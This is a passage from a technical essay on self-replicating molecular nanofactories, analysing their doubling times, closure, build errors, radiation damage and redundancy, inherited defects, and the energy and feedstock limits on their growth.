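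But evolution did not select flies or rats for the shortest possible doubling time, so we have no reason to think that engineers couldn't do better. The fruit fly shows that something with legs, wings and a brain can double in about a day.

The fly may also make fast copying look too easy. Animals eat food that already contains sugars, amino acids and other finished molecules, whereas an industry that starts from rock must first extract and purify its materials. A LEGO robot in Freitas and Merkle's chart is an example of how much finished parts help, since it copies itself unusually fast for its mass. But plants can grow quickly without finished food. Duckweed builds itself from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals, and doubles in about 1.3 to 4.5 days.

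Most published nanofactory designs are closer to the fruit fly, because they take in acetylene or other small molecules made elsewhere. Once the factories outgrew the existing supply, they could double only as fast as the chemical plants that make these molecules.

### Growing through a series of designs

Copying one design over and over is rarely the quickest way to a large factory. Suppose that Hall's single arm has to produce his system of mills, which contains 200,000 times as many atoms. One arm working alone would need more than 600 years. If the arms first copy themselves for k generations and then all start on the mills, the total time, measured in replication times, is

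k + S / (s × 2^k)

where S is the size of the target and s is the size of one arm. Each extra generation adds one to the first term and halves the second. The total is smallest when the arms together reach about 69 percent of the size of the target (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). In this case the arms should copy themselves for 17 generations, which takes 472 hours and produces 131,072 arms. They then build the mills in another 42 hours, so the whole job takes about three weeks.

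Hall then considered a series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the one before and twice as fast at copying itself. The best plan is to let each design double twice and have the resulting four machines build the first machine of the next design. Starting from the single arm, it takes about 100 hours to reach the second design, another 50 to reach the third, another 25 for the fourth, and so on, so the total never exceeds 200 hours however many designs there are. That is a little over eight days, although Hall gives it as a week and a half. He called the scheme "Zeno's Factory".

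Hall follows the series to about the 25th design, which by his numbers would weigh roughly 400 grams and copy itself in six milliseconds. Power and materials would run short long before that. But the late designs add almost nothing to the total time, so the scheme doesn't need them. The eighth design would be ready after about eight days, have about as many atoms as the mills, and copy itself in a more believable 13 minutes.

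All eight designs would have to be ready almost from the start, and each would have to work. Hall concluded that designing the machines would limit the pace more than building them. The eight-day figure would therefore be a poor guide to the real schedule if each design needed laboratory tests.

Phoenix makes a similar calculation for his own factory. Growing from a single assembler to the full factory takes more than fifty enlargements and 250 to 300 production cycles, or about 40 days, "if every design works correctly the first time". At twelve hours per copy, another 27 doublings would turn the one factory into more than a million tonnes of factories in two weeks. The whole process would take just under eight weeks, assuming unlimited feedstock and power. A design flaw that took a week to fix would add as much time as fourteen doublings.

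Hall later went further, guessing in a post for the Foresight Institute that once a complete desktop nanofactory existed, a succession of better designs could replace all the infrastructure on Earth within a month. He also expected that desktop nanofactories would be unable to copy themselves for most of their history. Large industrial plants would make them, because specialised machines are cheaper and faster at every stage of production.

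### What closure adds

A factory can make products very quickly and still be unable to make another factory. Nick Szabo raised this objection to *Nanosystems* in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* (1994). According to Szabo, Drexler inferred fast self-copying largely from how freely a molecular arm can move and how many movements it makes per second. Szabo, who credits Tim May with the point, replied that counting loosely specified operations is far easier than designing a machine that correctly performs every step from raw molecules to a finished copy, of which there could be trillions.

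In Hall's formula, the speed of the arm determines a, but nobody can know s until the design is complete, because the machine has to build itself. Szabo gives the example of a ratchet inside the arm whose atoms are hard to place. Placing them might take a more elaborate arm or extra machinery to deliver the molecules, which the system would also have to make. Trying to make the last one percent of the parts could therefore add more missing parts than it supplies. Szabo thought it possible that no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms can copy itself. Hall assumed that same size for his single arm.

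Drexler's safety margin covers an assembler nearly seven times larger than he expected, but it would not help if the assembler could not make one of its own parts at all. Szabo said that there was no good theory of the minimum complexity needed for self-copying, but he did not claim to have shown that it was impossible. He thought there might be many workable solutions, since self-copying life arose fairly early in Earth's history.

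The problem may be worst for the fastest designs. Each station in a molecular mill performs only one operation, so a factory made of mills would need very many different stations to make every part of its mills. Phoenix left mills out of his design partly because nobody had worked out how many stations that would take.

Hall tests for closure with a diagram that has a point for each type of machine in the factory and an arrow to each point from whatever makes that machine. The factory can copy itself if every point has at least one arrow that starts inside the factory. Other inputs, even the instructions, may come from outside. "Vitamin" is Freitas and Merkle's term for a part that the system needs but cannot make, and they count at least one type of vitamin molecule in their own assembler.

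A factory with full closure can still be slow, because a copy isn't finished until the part that takes longest to make is done. Suppose a factory can produce its own mass in an hour, except for one percent that only a general-purpose arm can make, a thousand times more slowly. That one percent would take 36 seconds at the normal rate but takes ten hours at the slower one, so the whole copy takes ten hours. Extra arms would shorten the wait, but the factory would have to copy those too.

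Szabo suspected that generality always trades off against speed. Bacteria multiply quickly but depend on other organisms for much of what they need, while lichens, perhaps the simplest living things that supply themselves, grow slowly. Many algae don't fit this pattern well, since they also supply themselves but still double within a day. For molecular machines, he expected very fast robots that make one class of products and cannot copy themselves.

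Phoenix and selenite0 disagreed about how much would change once a system could make the last one percent of its own parts. Phoenix expected manufacturing costs to fall at least a thousandfold. selenite0 expected the first such system to copy itself slowly and to be worse than specialised factories at making anything else, until engineers had spent some time improving it.

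## Would errors and radiation damage stop the copying?

Most published replication times are based on the assumption that every copy works. Four kinds of fault could slow real growth or stop it. A machine can misplace atoms while building. Radiation, heat or wear can damage a finished machine. The instructions can become corrupted. A faulty machine can also build defects into its copies, which may then pass them on.

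### Misplaced atoms

Suppose that each operation goes wrong with probability p, that errors occur independently, and that one error ruins the product. If the product takes N operations, the chance that it comes out perfect is

yield = (1 − p)^N

For small p, this is approximately e^(−pN). Drexler's design for a molecular arm has about four million atoms, and Freitas and Merkle raise this to ten million to allow for supports. If each of the ten million atoms takes one operation, half of all arms are perfect when p is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, or one error in 14 million operations. With one error per million operations, only one arm in 22,000 would be perfect.

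Larger machines need lower error rates. Phoenix examines Merkle's proposed assembler, which has about half a billion atoms. Its graphite sheath of 25 million atoms keeps contaminants out, and a single gap could let in a molecule that ruins the work. The assembler makes two copies and then destroys itself to release them, so the stock shrinks if more than half of the copies fail. Phoenix concludes that the error rate must be below one in 25 million, and probably close to one in a billion. Even at one error per billion operations, the formula gives a yield of only 61 percent.

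Heat is the most basic cause of misplaced atoms, because everything vibrates and the tip of a tool never stays exactly where the machine puts it. Freitas calculates the size of the effect from

typical displacement = √(k × temperature / stiffness)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a diamond part a few nanometres across, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the displacement is about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature and half that in liquid nitrogen. An atom is about 0.3 nanometres wide.

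The typical displacement is small, but one unusually large swing is enough to cause an error. Suppose a reaction goes wrong if the tip strays by 0.125 nanometres, half the distance between neighbouring carbon sites on a common diamond surface. Thermal motion follows a bell curve, so a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays that far in a given direction about four times in ten billion. If the stiffness doubles, this falls to about two times in 10¹⁸. Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, used this sensitivity to stiffness to defend Drexler's mechanical computers, arguing that their error rate of 10⁻¹² was only a design target and that parts twice as big would be twice as stiff and much more reliable.

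Drexler calculated that a stiff arm working in a vacuum at room temperature could have an error rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵. He expected mature systems to reach that rate, but Freitas and Merkle report that he thought 10⁻⁸ would be enough for his minimal assembler of 20 million atoms. At 10⁻⁸, about 82 percent of the assemblers would have no errors. A one-kilogram factory contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so even at 10⁻¹⁵ each copy would have about 50 billion atoms out of place and would have to work despite them.

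These calculations also leave out much of the chemistry. A tool can reach the right site and still cause the wrong reaction, the surface can rearrange itself afterwards, or a stray molecule can reach the tip first. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* lists all of these as open problems. It also lists the need to assess whether the basic reactions for diamond are reliable enough to use without error checking.

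Stray molecules are probably the easiest of these problems to solve. In an ordinary ultra-high vacuum, a stray molecule would spoil an exposed reactive site after about 1,000 seconds on average. But a sealed box of 10,000 cubic micrometres at the same pressure contains only about a third of a stray molecule on average, and smaller boxes contain even fewer.

Experimenters have measured yields of 84 to 100 percent, but over far too few operations to test Drexler's figures. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million operations without an error.

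### Testing parts and discarding the bad ones

A machine can make an unreliable operation more reliable by repeating it, even without checking the result. Suppose a tool fails to deliver its atom once in a thousand tries, and repeating the movement does no harm if the first try worked. Three tries in a row would then all fail only once in a billion times. Repetition doesn't fix an atom that has bonded in the wrong place.

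The factory can deal with those errors by building in small pieces and testing each one. If it builds the ten-million-atom arm from 100 modules of 100,000 atoms each, with one error per million operations, about 90 percent of the modules come out perfect. It can discard the others, so it has to make only about 110 modules for every 100 it uses. If it built each arm whole, it would have to make 22,000 arms to get one good one.

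This requires a good test. Assuming that joining the modules adds no errors, about 90 percent of the arms are perfect if the test misses one bad module in a hundred, but fewer than 1 percent are perfect if it misses half of the bad modules.

Phoenix's factory builds in blocks of about 1.4 billion atoms. With an error rate of 10⁻⁸, the average block would contain 14 errors, so chemistry accurate enough for Drexler's minimal assembler would be too error-prone for this factory. With an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, about one block in 700,000 would contain an error.

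When a fabricator makes a faulty block, the factory shuts that fabricator down and leaves the block there permanently, while a neighbouring fabricator makes a replacement. Phoenix considers this acceptable as long as building errors are not much more common than radiation damage, which affects about one fabricator in ten million per three-hour cycle. By that standard, even an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ is roughly fifteen times too high. He accepts that with less reliable chemistry the factory would need a way to find and discard faulty blocks.

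To find misshapen blocks, the factory might have to check every block's surface by touch, a total of about 34,000 square metres for one ten-centimetre product. The area halves with each stage of assembly, so Phoenix would rather test later, when some of the misshapen blocks will also have failed to fit. He would not look for faults inside the blocks, since products have to tolerate some internal damage anyway.

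The Nanofactory Collaboration expects that early experiments may need a test after every step, but thinks that eliminating those tests is probably essential for running huge numbers of tools in parallel. Testing could therefore make a factory with unreliable chemistry workable, but the factory would copy itself more slowly.

### How much damage radiation does

A steel gear can lose billions of atoms without turning any differently, but a gear a few nanometres wide may have only a few thousand atoms, and one atom sticking out of a sliding surface can jam it. Freitas therefore assumes that a machine fails as soon as one atom is displaced. His model leaves out gradual wear because atomically smooth surfaces are either unchanged after each cycle or have already failed. Most of the remaining damage comes from background radiation, which he considers the hardest kind to reduce.

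Natural background radiation delivers roughly one milligray a year (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram). A cubic micrometre of diamond weighs 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so it absorbs about 22 electronvolts a year. An ionisation, in which radiation knocks an electron out of an atom, takes around 30 electronvolts, so a cubic micrometre has roughly one ionisation a year. At the same dose, a one-kilogram factory has some 2 × 10¹⁰ ionisations an hour.

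However, ionisations arrive in groups. A fast cosmic-ray particle loses about 600 electronvolts in crossing a micrometre of diamond, enough for 20 ionisations. If the whole dose came from such particles, a given cubic micrometre would have a three or four percent chance of being hit in any year.

This is close to the figure in *Nanosystems*, where, according to Phoenix, Drexler estimated that an unshielded cubic micrometre of small parts has up to a three percent chance of damage per year. Counting every passing particle as fatal would thus give about the same figure as Drexler's. That may be too pessimistic, since an ionised atom often recovers its electron without any bond breaking. But nobody has measured how diamond machinery of this kind responds to radiation, and Phoenix calls the effects "still-unknown".

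At Drexler's rate, a single fabricator 200 nanometres wide has a 98 percent chance of lasting a century, but a five-micrometre cube of the same machinery with no spare parts has a 98 percent chance of failing within a year.

Radiation hardly matters for a small assembler. The Merkle-Freitas design has about 200 million atoms and takes roughly nine days to copy itself, with about a one-in-a-million chance of a radiation hit in that time. This makes it practical to discard the whole device after any error. Freitas and Merkle point out that discarding devices stops being practical as the design gets bigger. They expect the first problems at the sites that pick up feedstock, which must handle more molecules without accepting a wrong one. At larger sizes, a radiation hit during copying becomes practically certain. The device also can't be made too small, because smaller parts are less stiff and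 more likely to respond incorrectly to the pressure pulses that control them.

### Spare parts in a large factory

Phoenix's factory would lose about ten billion fabricators in each three-hour cycle. It has no means of repairing them and relies on spares. Each stage of assembly needs blocks from eight smaller units, so he provides nine. The stage then fails only if at least two of the nine units fail. There are 36 ways to choose two units from nine, so if each unit fails with a small probability q,

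probability that the stage fails ≈ 36 × q²

The probability q that a single fabricator fails within a year is about 0.00024. The stage above it fails with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, the next with 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the one after that with about 10⁻¹⁸. Phoenix uses nine units, one of them a spare, in each of the first four stages and eight in each of the rest. The spares add about 60 percent to the mass of the fabricators. Even if fabricators failed ten times as often as he assumes, the factory would have about a one in 100,000 chance of breaking down in a year. But if q is above about 3.2 percent, a stage with a spare is less reliable than the units that feed it, and adding more such stages makes the factory less reliable.

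The formula also assumes that units fail independently. Phoenix assumes that moderate shielding will leave only damage at widely spaced points, but a fast cosmic-ray particle would cause about four ionisations in every 200-nanometre block on its path. If a single ionisation can disable a block, one particle could disable a row of neighbouring blocks, including both a working fabricator and its spare. Phoenix would respond by placing spares where a single track could not hit both a unit and its spare. He expects this to complicate the layout and carry a small penalty in speed and power. It also conflicts with his requirement that spares sit close to the units they replace so that their blocks can go to the same place.

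So the redundancy scheme probably works on Earth, but how much redundancy it needs depends on how many ionisations it takes to disable a molecular machine, which experiments have not yet established.

### Shielding, sunlight and space

Some kinds of radiation are easy to shield against. Less than a millimetre of solid material stops alpha particles, which do the most concentrated damage. Gamma rays are harder to stop, and halving the number of typical ones takes about a centimetre of lead. Many cosmic-ray particles pass through metres of rock. Phoenix expects that a project to build the first machines could use much heavier shielding than a small product could. A self-copying factory would also have to shield its copies, although ordinary rock or water would do.

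Some of the radiation would come from the factory itself, so an outer shield could not stop it. Carbon from the air contains a trace of radioactive carbon-14, which would give diamond machinery about 0.06 milligrays a year, or six percent of the background dose. Carbon from coal or oil contains almost none, because its carbon-14 has had millions of years to decay.

For small machines working in the open, sunlight is probably a bigger problem than background radiation, since ultraviolet light can break chemical bonds. Phoenix allows walls one micrometre thick to keep out ultraviolet light, contaminants and physical damage. Such walls would add a negligible amount to the volume of a tabletop factory, but around a one-micrometre cube they would make up 96 percent of the total volume. Yudkowsky and Soares object that Freitas allowed for too much shielding in his blackout calculation. They seem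 to be right about background radiation, because an unshielded one-micrometre machine would go decades between hits. Whether they are right about ultraviolet light depends on how thin a layer would be enough to protect the machine.

Doses in space are much higher. The spacecraft carrying NASA's Curiosity rover to Mars measured about half a milligray per day, which over a year is roughly 180 times the dose assumed above. If damage rises in proportion, each fabricator would have about a four percent chance of failing in a year, and failures would reach the 3.2 percent limit for Phoenix's spares after about nine months. The real damage could be worse, because cosmic rays in space include heavy nuclei that leave dense tracks.

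A factory that copies itself in a day would accumulate very little damage before its copy was finished. The higher dose matters more for a seed factory that spends years travelling to an asteroid or another planet. Such a factory would need more spares or a way to repair itself on arrival. Engineers already design ordinary spacecraft hardware with a margin, under the NASA laboratory JPL's guideline *Radiation Design Margin Requirement* (1996), because they can't predict exactly how sensitive the hardware will be to radiation.

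### Growth when some copies fail

Failures reduce the growth rate in two ways. Some copies never work, and some working machines break down. If Y is the yield of working copies, T is the replication time and d is the rate at which working machines fail, then

growth rate = ln(1 + Y) / T − d

Each machine attempts one copy in time T, so the working stock multiplies by 1 + Y in that time. If every copy is perfect and no machine breaks down, Y is 1, d is 0 and the stock doubles every T. The stock shrinks if d is greater than ln(1 + Y)/T. The table applies this to a machine with a replication time of one day.

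| Yield of working copies | Doubling time without breakdowns | Time for 60 doublings | Shortest average working life that allows growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day | 60 days | 1.4 days |
| 90% | 1.1 days | 65 days | 1.6 days |
| 50% | 1.7 days | 103 days | 2.5 days |
| 10% | 7.3 days | 14 months | 10.5 days |
| 1% | 70 days | 11 years | 100 days |

A poor yield alone does not stop the growth, because even at one percent the number of working machines doubles every ten weeks. The exception is Merkle's self-destroying assembler, whose numbers grow only if the yield is above 50 percent. A poor yield does waste a lot of material, though. At ten percent, there would be nine defective copies for every working machine, and the factories would have to recycle them or find ten times as much feedstock.

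Breakdowns can stop the growth. Suppose a machine has no spares, takes a day to make each perfect copy of itself, and fails at the first radiation hit. At Drexler's damage rate, such machines can multiply only if each contains less than about 8,400 cubic micrometres of machinery, the volume of a cube about 20 micrometres wide. If copying takes an hour, the limit is a cube about 60 micrometres wide. Hits on unfinished copies would lower both limits somewhat. Anything large enough to handle would need spares or repair.

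Spares almost eliminate the effect of radiation. Phoenix set a limit of a three percent chance of factory failure per year. For a factory that copies itself in twelve hours, failures at that rate would reduce the growth rate by less than one part in ten thousand.

A design flaw could do far more harm than radiation. If some bearing seized after an average of fifteen hours of use, factories that took twelve hours to copy themselves would fail faster than they could be replaced, even if every copy were perfect. The flaw would affect all the factories, so spares of the same design would not help.

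### Defects that pass from one generation to the next

The growth formula treats every working copy as equally good, but a machine with a defect might still be able to copy itself and build the defect into its copies. For example, a worn lathe cuts inaccurate parts, and a lathe made from those parts would cut even worse ones.

Building with atoms gives some protection against this kind of drift, because a carbon atom either bonds at a given site or doesn't. An arm slightly out of position therefore usually produces exactly the same part as a perfectly positioned one, so small inaccuracies don't add up from one generation to the next. A larger defect can persist only if the faulty machine still works and reproduces the same defect in its copies.

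Suppose this happens in a fraction h of all copies, and the faulty machines copy themselves as fast as the sound ones. After 60 doublings, the sound fraction is (1 − h/2)^60. We halve h because parents keep working alongside their copies, so the average machine is only 30 copyings away from the first one. At the end, 74 percent of the machines are still sound if h is one percent, but fewer than five percent are if h is ten percent. Testing each new machine before it copies itself would keep h low, provided the test doesn't use a defective machine as its standard.

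Errors in the instructions work in the same way if each machine copies its parent's plan. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) simulates a system of this kind, inspired by processes inside living cells. Two small machines duplicate a tape of instructions, and four others read the tape and build. The simulation leaves out damage, because Lano assumes that blocks never break apart once glued. In a real system, the tape would contain errors. If the plan had a billion bits and copying made one error per ten billion bits, 9.5 percent of copies would add at least one error, and only about five percent of the machines would have a perfect plan after 60 doublings.

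Selection can remove some of these errors if corrupted machines copy themselves more slowly. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in the 1970s when this is enough. For a plan of L symbols, each of which has a probability u of changing in a copying, the original persists in the long run only if

σ × (1 − u)^L > 1

where σ is how many times as fast the original copies itself as the corrupted versions do. Beyond this limit, Eigen's error threshold, the original disappears into a crowd of variants. In the billion-bit example, (1 − u)^L is about 0.905. If corruption halves a machine's copying speed, σ is 2, the product is 1.81, and the original persists. If corruption slows a machine by only five percent, the product is about 0.95 and the original is eventually lost. Mild errors are therefore the dangerous ones in this setting.

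Engineers can avoid the threshold by keeping the plan in one central computer that broadcasts instructions to the machines, so that every generation is built from the original plan instead of a copy of it. A corrupted signal then affects only the copies being built at the time. Freitas and Merkle adopted this broadcast architecture for their own assembler.

Machines that do carry their own plans could check them against a checksum, a short number computed from the whole plan. A 256-bit checksum would miss a random error with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. Corrupted instructions are therefore the easiest of the four faults to prevent, because a computer can check a whole plan quickly, while nobody knows how to check every atom of a finished machine.

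### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

A master plan's accuracy depends on the computer that stores and sends it, and that computer's parts can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied how to build a reliable logic circuit from components that each sometimes give the wrong output. He treated error as an essential part of the design problem rather than an accident.

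The simplest method is to run three copies of each step and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong one percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if the voting component also errs one percent of the time, the result is still wrong about one percent of the time. Voting still helps because it keeps errors from accumulating. A chain of 100 steps without voting has a 63 percent chance of at least one error. With three parallel chains that vote after every step, the error rate stays near one percent however long the chain is.

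To get below one percent, von Neumann replaced each wire with a large bundle of wires carrying the same signal. The bundle's value is the one most of its wires carry, so single failures don't matter as long as voting components keep correcting the wires that disagree. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) state in lecture slides about the paper that the probability of error approaches zero with enough redundancy. This works only if the components are reliable enough, because otherwise the voting adds more errors than it removes.

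Stored information also decays wherever a computer keeps it, so the computer has to keep refreshing it (Gács 1986). A master plan in a vault would therefore need regular checks against other copies.

Protection of this kind requires extra hardware, but not an impossible amount. *From Components to Architecture*, by Rogenmoser and Benini, describes a spacecraft chip that handles more than 99.9 percent of faults. It takes 2.71 times the area of an unprotected chip, compared with 3.48 times for a design that triplicates everything. A nanofactory with one central computer would need the extra area only once, while Phoenix's factory, which has a computer for every few thousand fabricators, would need it for each computer.

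Von Neumann's result applies to signals and doesn't directly show that a reliable factory is possible. A circuit can correct errors by voting, which means instantly comparing three signals and discarding the odd one out. A factory can't correct half-built arms this way, so it has to make extra arms and discard those that fail a test. Its reliability therefore depends on good inspection in a way that a circuit's doesn't.

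### Could the machines evolve?

Writers have worried since the 1910s that self-copying machines could get out of control, according to Freitas and Merkle. One version of the worry is that copying errors would let the machines evolve, as bacteria do, into forms that nobody designed. For this to happen, some errors would have to pass to the next generation, the altered machines would still have to work, and some of them would have to copy themselves faster than the original.

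Small machines carry the greater risk. Freitas and Merkle estimate that microscopic replicators could produce offspring up to a million times faster than large ones, which gives many more chances for a useful change, "if their design foolishly permits" it. A million tonnes of Drexler's billion-atom assemblers would be about 5 × 10²⁵ machines. If one copying in 10²⁰ produced a particular change, that change would have happened about 500,000 times by the time that many machines had been built.

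Most changes would probably break the machine. Living things can evolve partly because a protein with one altered amino acid often still works. An arm made of stiff, closely fitted parts is less likely to work after a part changes. But nobody has tested how often such a machine would survive a random change, and with 10²⁵ machines, even a very low rate could leave many altered machines working.

A safer design removes inheritance by having a central computer send the machines all their instructions, so that a machine with a random fault has no plan to pass on. It could still spread a physical defect that reproduces itself, much as prions (misfolded proteins) make other proteins misfold, but such a defect has few ways to vary and so little scope to evolve. Checksums give similar protection to machines that carry their own plans, unless the fault is in the part that does the checking. If several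 independent parts checked each plan, a corrupted plan would get through only if all of them failed at once.

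## Where would the matter and energy come from?

A factory that copied itself perfectly would still stop growing when it ran out of raw material, electricity or cooling. Most published replication times are calculated as if all three were always available. That is reasonable for the first few tonnes of factories, which could run on bottled gas and mains electricity, but not for the last ten or fifteen doublings.

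### What the designs take in

The usual feedstock is a hydrocarbon, a compound of carbon and hydrogen. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists natural gas, propane and acetylene, plus small amounts of molecules that supply elements such as nitrogen and silicon. A nanofactory would also need electricity and a way to get rid of heat. The assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed would float in liquid octane with acetylene dissolved in it. It would build with the carbon and turn the leftover hydrogen into more octane.

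Hydrocarbons supply energy as well as carbon, because they burn. Freitas reports an example from Drexler in which the factory keeps the carbon and lets the hydrogen combine with oxygen. This releases 17 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of diamond-like material produced. One megajoule is about 0.28 kilowatt-hours. Nearly 2 MJ of this goes into making the product more orderly than the feedstock, and the mills and computers turn another 3 MJ into heat, leaving a surplus of 12 MJ.

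By these figures, Drexler's factory, which makes a kilogram an hour, would produce about 830 watts of waste heat and 3.3 kilowatts of spare power. But joining the parts into larger products also takes energy. Freitas estimates about 13 MJ per kilogram, which would use up the whole surplus.

Other estimates are far apart:

| Process | Energy per kilogram made | Power at 1 kg per hour |
|---|---|---|
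| Drexler's theoretical best case | 0.1 MJ | 28 watts |
| Drexler's hydrocarbon example, heat only | 3 MJ | 830 watts |
| *E. coli* bacterium growing on glucose | 48 MJ | 13 kilowatts |
| Drexler's figure for wasteful but simpler chemistry | 100 MJ | 28 kilowatts |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | about 500 MJ | 140 kilowatts |
| Merkle-Freitas assembler | 3.8 million MJ | 1 gigawatt |

The best case requires chemical steps that are almost perfectly reversible, and nobody has designed a system that achieves this. At the other extreme, the Merkle-Freitas assembler gets its power from sound waves and puts about 0.001 percent of it into forming bonds. Making one kilogram of these assemblers per hour would take the output of a large nuclear reactor. Freitas and Merkle published two figures for this device that differ by a factor of 1,000. The lower one seems to come from reading a mass in grams as kilograms,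 since 200 million carbon atoms weigh 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms.

Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat. *Nanosystems* has a whole chapter on energy dissipation, so rcarlberg's complaint in *What About Waste Heat?* that the book gives the problem one dismissive mention is unfair. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, lists as one of the book's main claims that engineers could cool a 100-kilowatt system with a volume of one cubic centimetre.

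Cooling the machinery only moves the heat somewhere else, however. Phoenix's factory would be cooled by a fluid full of tiny capsules of ice, an idea of Drexler's, and the same fluid would carry the feedstock. At 200 kilowatts, the factory would melt about 0.6 kilograms of ice per second, which a refrigerator outside would have to freeze again.

### Building from air

A factory that grows independently of gas fields and chemical plants cannot rely on them for hydrocarbons, but it can take carbon from the air anywhere. That carbon is bound to oxygen as carbon dioxide, and separating the two takes as much energy as burning the carbon released. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives about 33 MJ per kilogram for turning carbon dioxide into diamond. No machine can do it with less. Collecting the carbon dioxide from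 the air adds at least another 1.6 MJ.

A kilogram of carbon is spread through about 4,700 cubic metres of air, roughly the volume of two Olympic swimming pools. Suppose a one-kilogram factory makes a kilogram of product per hour from this carbon, using the minimum energy. It needs 33 MJ per hour, or about 9 kilowatts. A good solar panel in a sunny place delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so the factory needs 230 square metres of panels.

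Ordinary panels of that area would weigh more than two tonnes. Even very thin ones, at 100 grams per square metre, would weigh 23 kilograms. To double, the factory has to make a copy of itself and another 23 kilograms of panels, which takes 24 hours instead of one.

Even a factory that worked a thousand times as fast would hardly shorten the doubling time, because it would still be limited by the solar energy the panels collect. Nights are a smaller problem. The system could avoid storing electricity by having about five kilograms of factory, enough to use the full midday power, and leaving it idle after dark.

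Large solar fields would also run short of carbon dioxide. At this rate, each square metre uses about 100 grams of carbon a day, which is all the carbon in the air above it to a height of 490 metres. Wind would bring fresh air to a small field, but air reaching the middle of a field a hundred kilometres wide would already have lost carbon dioxide to many kilometres of other factories.

Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* points to plants as evidence that building at the molecular scale need not take much energy. Plants build enormous quantities of wood and leaves from air, but they need at least the same minimum energy to obtain their carbon, and they get it from sunlight. They also build slowly. By Freitas's figures, land plants fix an average of 0.43 kilograms of carbon per square metre per year, while the factory in this example would fix about 38.

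Machines could get carbon more easily by consuming plants. Biomass supplies both carbon and energy, and Freitas estimates that an average square metre of land holds about 100 MJ of chemical energy, ten times what it would receive from the sun on a cloudless day. But Freitas thought machines might not be able to turn all of this carbon into diamond without another source of power. They would also destroy the living world in the process, which is the "grey goo" scenario Freitas was studying.

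### Energy payback time

The air-fed factory is an example of a general limit. If a power system has to supply the energy for its own expansion, it can grow no faster than its energy payback time allows. For a solar panel,

payback time = (mass per square metre × energy per kilogram) / power per square metre

The panels in the example take 0.1 × 33 million / 40 = 82,500 seconds, or about 23 hours, to generate the energy used to make them. If every new strip of panel starts working as soon as it is finished, growth compounds, and the doubling time is 0.69 times as long, or 16 hours.

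The heavier solar panels are, the longer they take to generate the energy used to make them. When Freitas estimated the price of solar power from nanofactories, he assumed that each square metre of panels and supports would weigh about 0.7 kilograms and deliver 12.5 watts. Even if making them took only the minimum energy, such panels would need 22 days to generate that much.

A young population of factories can avoid the limit by buying power. Suppose the factories run on purchased hydrocarbons, lose 100 MJ per kilogram as heat, and have a one-gigawatt supply, the output of a large power station. They could double every hour until they weighed about 36 tonnes. Starting from a microgram, this would take 45 doublings, or about two days. After that, the purchased power would let them add only 36 tonnes per hour, so reaching a million tonnes would take more than three years.

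To go faster, the factories would have to build their own power supply. About 2,500 tonnes of the thin panels would deliver one gigawatt. Making a million tonnes of panels would mean increasing the factories' total power about 400-fold, which takes nearly nine doublings. The table shows how long that would take if the carbon comes from air.

| Energy to make 1 kg from air | Payback time of thin panels | Doubling time | Time from a 1-gigawatt supply to a million tonnes |
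|---|---|---|---|
| 33 MJ (the minimum) | 23 hours | 16 hours | 6 days |
| 133 MJ (with Drexler's 100 MJ of heat) | 3.9 days | 2.7 days | 23 days |
| 540 MJ (with Phoenix's power use) | 16 days | 11 days | 3 months |
| 3.8 million MJ (Merkle-Freitas assembler) | 300 years | 210 years | 1,800 years |

So energy efficiency, which is mostly left out of the published replication times, could determine whether growth takes days or months. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they omit cables, delays and the mass of the factories. Nearly all of the million tonnes would be solar panels, leaving little for computers.

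### Solar power designed for speed

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mainly because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. A 2026 analysis of solar power for an economy run by AI and robots describes panels in which every part is designed to last one year and be as light as possible. If the stock of panels doubles every few weeks, most panels at any time are new, so there is little reason to make them last longer.

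The resulting panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. It would have two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, each half a micrometre thick. Most of the rest is plastic film. Each square metre weighs 100 grams, takes about 4 MJ to make by current industrial methods, and generates that much energy in a little over a day.

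Copper cables collect the panels' electricity, converters raise its voltage, and aluminium lines carry it to the factories. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust-like ore into iron, supply power at night. Building the batteries takes 3.8 MJ per megajoule of storage, and building long power lines can take more energy than building the panels. With the necessary equipment included, a system that uses its power on the spot without storage generates the energy needed to build it in 1.7 days. A system that sends its power 1,000 kilometres takes 10 to 12 days.

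But the factories that make panels and cables also take energy to build. In a slow economy this hardly matters, since a smelter runs for decades and its cost is spread over a huge output. In a fast-growing economy, most smelters are new and have produced very little. The analysis captures this with an equation for the growth rate g:

1 = g × A + g² × B

A is the energy payback time of the power system alone, and B measures the energy used to build its factories. The g² term appears because faster growth makes the factories younger on average, so each has had less time to make up for the energy used to build it. For the 1,000-kilometre system with batteries, A is 10.4 days and B is 154 square days, which gives a growth rate g of 5.4 percent a day and a doubling time of 13 days. If building the factories took no energy, the doubling time would be about 7 days.

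The last step is to add delays. Refining copper takes a week, a new aluminium smelter must be heated slowly so that it doesn't crack, and a solar panel installed at sunset produces no power until morning.

| Solar system | Payback time | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
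| Power used on the spot, batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
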